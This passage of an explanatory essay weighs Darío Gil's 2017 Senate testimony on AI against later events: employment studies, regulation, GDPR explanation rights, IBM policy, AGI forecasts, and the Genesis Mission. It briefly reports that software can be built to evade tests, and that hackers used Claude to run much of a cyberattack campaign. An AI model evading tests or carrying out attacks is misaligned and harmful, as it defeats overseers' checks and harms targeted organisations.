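How much of the employment gap AI caused is still in dispute. In the researchers' main comparison, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points, and in a second sample it was 6 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, but AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

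Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT came out. By its release in November 2022, they had returned to roughly their earlier position, but they then kept falling. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. The link remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll data.

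The gap is much smaller in the government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups of young workers, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. Most of the discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration, according to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

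These averages may understate the risk to new collar workers. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap extended to workers up to age 30. They suggested that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

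## What did Gil want from government, and how has his advice aged?

Gil asked the government for research money, open data and better education, but very little new regulation. He gave his view of regulation most clearly in a written answer to Senator Hassan, who had asked whether some tasks were too sensitive to leave to algorithms. She cited false stories that Google and Facebook had promoted after a mass shooting in Las Vegas, and unsuitable videos that YouTube Kids had recommended to young children.

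Gil replied that people should judge each use of AI by its likely errors, who would suffer from them, and the risk of not using AI. He was comfortable with AI that helps doctors detect skin cancer, and more worried about automated trading and self-driving cars. But he wrote that in risky sectors such as finance and transport, existing safeguards were "properly designed to provide consumer protection" even as AI came into use.

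This did not deal with Hassan's examples. Banks and airlines have regulators who can inspect them, but no American agency had similar authority over the videos an app recommends to children. Gil's case is stronger in sectors that have a regulator. American credit law has long required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a loan, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that using an algorithm too complex to explain did not excuse them from this duty.

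Felten agreed with Gil and gave more detailed reasons. He said regulators could adjust existing rules, as the Department of Transportation was doing for self-driving cars, and that new rules could let companies do more, as with those the aviation regulator was writing for commercial drones. Castro wanted regulators to look at outcomes instead of demanding transparency, and to act mainly against firms that cause tangible harm. He called for "fewer cops and more sandboxes" (supervised trials). He also thought companies would often fix bias themselves, though the case of IBM's face analysis software suggests outsiders may need to find it first.

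The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disagreed with all three. In its letter, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, EPIC wrote that "Congress must regulate AI" because algorithms were denying people jobs, housing and credit for reasons those people could not learn. It did not think testing a system's inputs and outputs was enough, since a company can design a program to evade tests. EPIC cited Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. The example is a problem for Gil's hope that exhaustive testing would create trust, but it partly supports Castro, because researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road rather than reading its code.

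### The bills

Senator Schatz said he would introduce a bill to create an independent federal commission on AI. The commission would coordinate the 16 or more agencies that dealt with AI and take up ethical questions that existing law left unclear. For example, employers may not ask applicants about their religion or marital status, but software that searches social media may be able to infer both. Senators Young and Cantwell had a more modest bill to create a federal advisory committee.

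Gil welcomed the Senate's interest in AI but endorsed neither bill in his testimony. Espinel, whose association includes IBM, praised Schatz's bill as a way to improve understanding of AI.

Young and Cantwell's bill, the FUTURE of AI Act, did not pass. Congress did create a National AI Advisory Committee in a law that took effect in January 2021, and its first members included Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Congress never created the commission Schatz wanted, but in December 2020 it passed the AI in Government Act, which he sponsored. The act set up a centre of AI expertise for federal agencies and required the White House budget office to write guidance for them.

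That law did not include Schatz's rule that government should not buy AI it cannot explain. Taken literally, the rule would keep agencies from using any large language model, since nobody can fully explain how one reaches an answer. The rule is easier to defend for decisions about someone's benefits or prison sentence, and Schatz had said it mattered especially for decisions about citizens' lives.

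Gil did get open data. Espinel had asked for the OPEN Government Data Act, which Schatz sponsored, and it became law in January 2019. It requires agencies to publish their data in forms computers can read, unless there is a reason not to.

Gil was more willing to ask for government action on disability. He wanted public investment in more diverse training data so that, for example, speech recognition would work for people who stutter. He also wanted the Justice Department to resume work on accessibility rules for public websites, which he said would "spur efforts by industry". The same reasoning applies to bias, but he did not make that argument.

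### Explanations in Europe

Gil wrote in his prepared statement that from May 2018 the European Union would require all automated decision-making AI systems to provide their reasoning. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did take effect that month, but he greatly overstated what it required.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Gil's doctor, who takes advice from AI but makes the decision, would normally fall outside this article.

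The article also does not mention a right to an explanation. The closest wording is in recital 71, part of an introduction that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but scholars disagreed about what this meant.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the law would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that legislators had considered a binding right and left it out. On their reading, a bank might only have to say that it considers income and past payments. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is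 meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Someone contesting a refusal needs to know that the bank's system counted three missed payments against them, particularly if they never missed any.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used their data to reach the result. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

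Companies can give this kind of explanation even for a deep neural network by changing an applicant's data and running the model again. The applicant learns what would have changed the result, but not whether the model should have used that information.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation for some high-risk uses. This right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the act's high-risk rules and making automated decisions easier to justify under contracts.

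Castro had warned against copying the European approach. He said a lender could not automate its whole business if every rejected applicant could appeal to a human, and that foreign competitors might not face the same limit. The lender would indeed need staff, but only for the applicants who appeal. A country can avoid much of the disadvantage against foreign competitors by applying its rules to any company that serves its residents, as the EU does.

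### IBM's position since 2017

By January 2020 IBM was asking for more regulation than Gil had. Its policy paper *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* proposed stricter rules for riskier uses. Companies would disclose when they use AI and test it for bias. Any system with significant effects on individuals should be able to explain its conclusions, which is close to the kind of rule Castro had opposed.

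Montgomery presented a version of this policy to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the same hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses instead of the technology itself, and pointed out that regulators already had authority in their own fields. That September, Krishna, IBM's chief executive, opposed licensing but said companies that build or deploy AI should not be immune from liability.

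IBM therefore kept Gil's preference for regulating AI sector by sector but dropped his assumption that the existing rules were enough. The policy also suits IBM's business, because the company sells software that helps companies document and monitor their AI, and it gives away models that a licensing system might make harder to distribute.

Regulating uses works well when the user is a bank or a hospital. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to draft letters and another to write malicious software. The second customer is unlikely to obey rules on use, so the developer may be the only one who can prevent the harm.

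### General AI

Gil told Senator Cruz that it would be "a mistake to guide our policy decisions" by the prospect of general AI. Whether that advice was sound is a separate question from whether his forecast was right.

Gil's forecast for general AI has aged badly. He called it "decades away at best", which implies 2037 at the earliest. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, according to the news site Digg. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, *Newsweek*, 2026).

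These people may be wrong too, and two of them work for companies that gain from high expectations. But Gil made a claim about the earliest plausible date, so even a modest chance of general AI in the next ten years counts against it.

His policy advice was weak even in 2017. He admitted that nobody knew when general AI would arrive, but that is not a reason to wait. When a government should start preparing depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning there will be. The EU took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, and most of the duties were set to apply later. A government that waits until scientists see a credible path to general AI may not have that long.

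Felten gave a better argument for the same policy. He told Cruz that today's risks were "baby versions" of those general AI would bring, so sensible policies now would also be practice for the future. Hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems would be useful practice, but experience with loan applications and drones would not help much with AI that improves itself. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of such AI if nobody constrains it.

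In Gil's defence, a detailed law on general AI written in 2017 would probably have covered the wrong technology, since the large language models behind the recent forecasts did not exist yet. Congress could still have paid researchers to track progress and study how to control more capable systems. Gil said universities were already starting to monitor progress and called the subject important, but he did not suggest that government support the work.

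### Cybersecurity and supercomputers

Gil was much more worried about cyberattacks. When Wicker asked whether an AI system could launch one without a human making the final decision, he said it was possible. He expected "AI against AI", because an attack that adapts to its surroundings would get past defences built on fixed rules. He advised the government to make AI for cybersecurity a national research priority, pay for the research and set standards for the security tools it buys.

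This warning has held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Gil's other request for research money was for the Department of Energy, where he now works. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas, who sat on the committee that allocates federal spending, had listed the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Defense, and asked which agencies he was missing. Gil named Energy, which runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers. He wanted it to combine traditional simulations, such as models of chemical processes, with machine learning.

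Suppose chemists want to find the best of a million compounds for a battery, and simulating each one takes an hour of supercomputer time. They could simulate 10,000, train a neural network on the results, and use it to predict the rest almost instantly. If they then simulate only the 1,000 most promising, they use 11,000 hours instead of a million. The second round of simulations catches compounds that the network overrated but misses good ones that it underrated, which are most likely to be compounds unlike any in the training set.

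IBM stood to benefit from this advice, since it was building two supercomputers for the department's laboratories. Gil also told Senator Udall that IBM had used Army-funded research in commercial products, including a service that predicts how weather affects traffic. But the case for public money also has grounds independent of IBM's needs. Gil argued that government can support research too far from a product to attract companies, and Felten warned that companies were hiring away the academics who train new researchers.

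### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, with Gil in charge. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (American Institute of Physics, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The first $320 million went largely to national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). In February the department published a list of 26 scientific challenges for the programme (Zhang, 2026).

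Much larger sums followed. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and the programme had 278 projects. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Not all of this is cash; Google, for example, contributed $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, according to AIP.

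In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million, and counted 297 projects in the first year. One, led by MIT, combines AI with supercomputer calculations of particle physics, much as Gil had suggested to Moran. Another will simulate an experimental fusion device so operators can try changes on a computer first. The full list is in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

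The first year has produced a computing platform, partners and funded teams, but it is too early to say whether science is more productive. Doubling productivity in ten years means raising it by about 7 percent a year. Whether laboratories find working materials or drugs for less money would be a better test than the number of papers, because AI also makes papers easier to write. Those savings may take most of the decade to show.

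Critics doubt that the administration's budget matches its ambitions. The administration asked Congress to cut the department's Office of Science, a major funder of physical science, by 15 percent, while a House committee proposed a 1 percent increase, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that cuts at the agencies leading Genesis could undermine it. Laboratories still need funding to make and test the compounds that AI suggests.

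Gil wants Congress to spend more on research generally and to write Genesis into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). This is consistent with his 2017 testimony, although the administration he serves proposed the cut. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, Wilkinson reported, and in November Senate appropriators proposed at most about $468 million for work on Genesis across three offices.

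Gil's department now calls AI "Super Intelligence". Giella explained that the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In the October awards, the Department of Energy used "SI" for tools that design enzymes, microchips and rare-earth extraction, though it sometimes called similar tools "AI". These are mostly what Gil called narrow AI in 2017, when he objected to people discussing present technology as if it were general AI.

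He has also changed his tone on the role of government. He told Axios that government should be "much more proactive" towards AI and shape new technologies before a crisis comes or a rival such as China gets ahead. He was talking mainly about research and competitiveness, so he was not necessarily calling for the regulation he thought unnecessary in 2017.

Gil's analogy for trust has changed from car brakes to scientific instruments. In *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), an interview with *Scientific American*, he compared AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes. AI that makes mistakes is safer to use in science than in a bank or a police department, because an experiment can show that a prediction was wrong before anyone relies on it.

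But Gil also spoke of systems that can "learn, adapt, reason and experiment", which telescopes cannot do. The order that created Genesis required the department to review its capacity for robotic laboratories in which AI directs the experiments. Such a laboratory may run without a person to approve each step, as Gil's doctor would. The limits on what the system is allowed to do would then matter much more.
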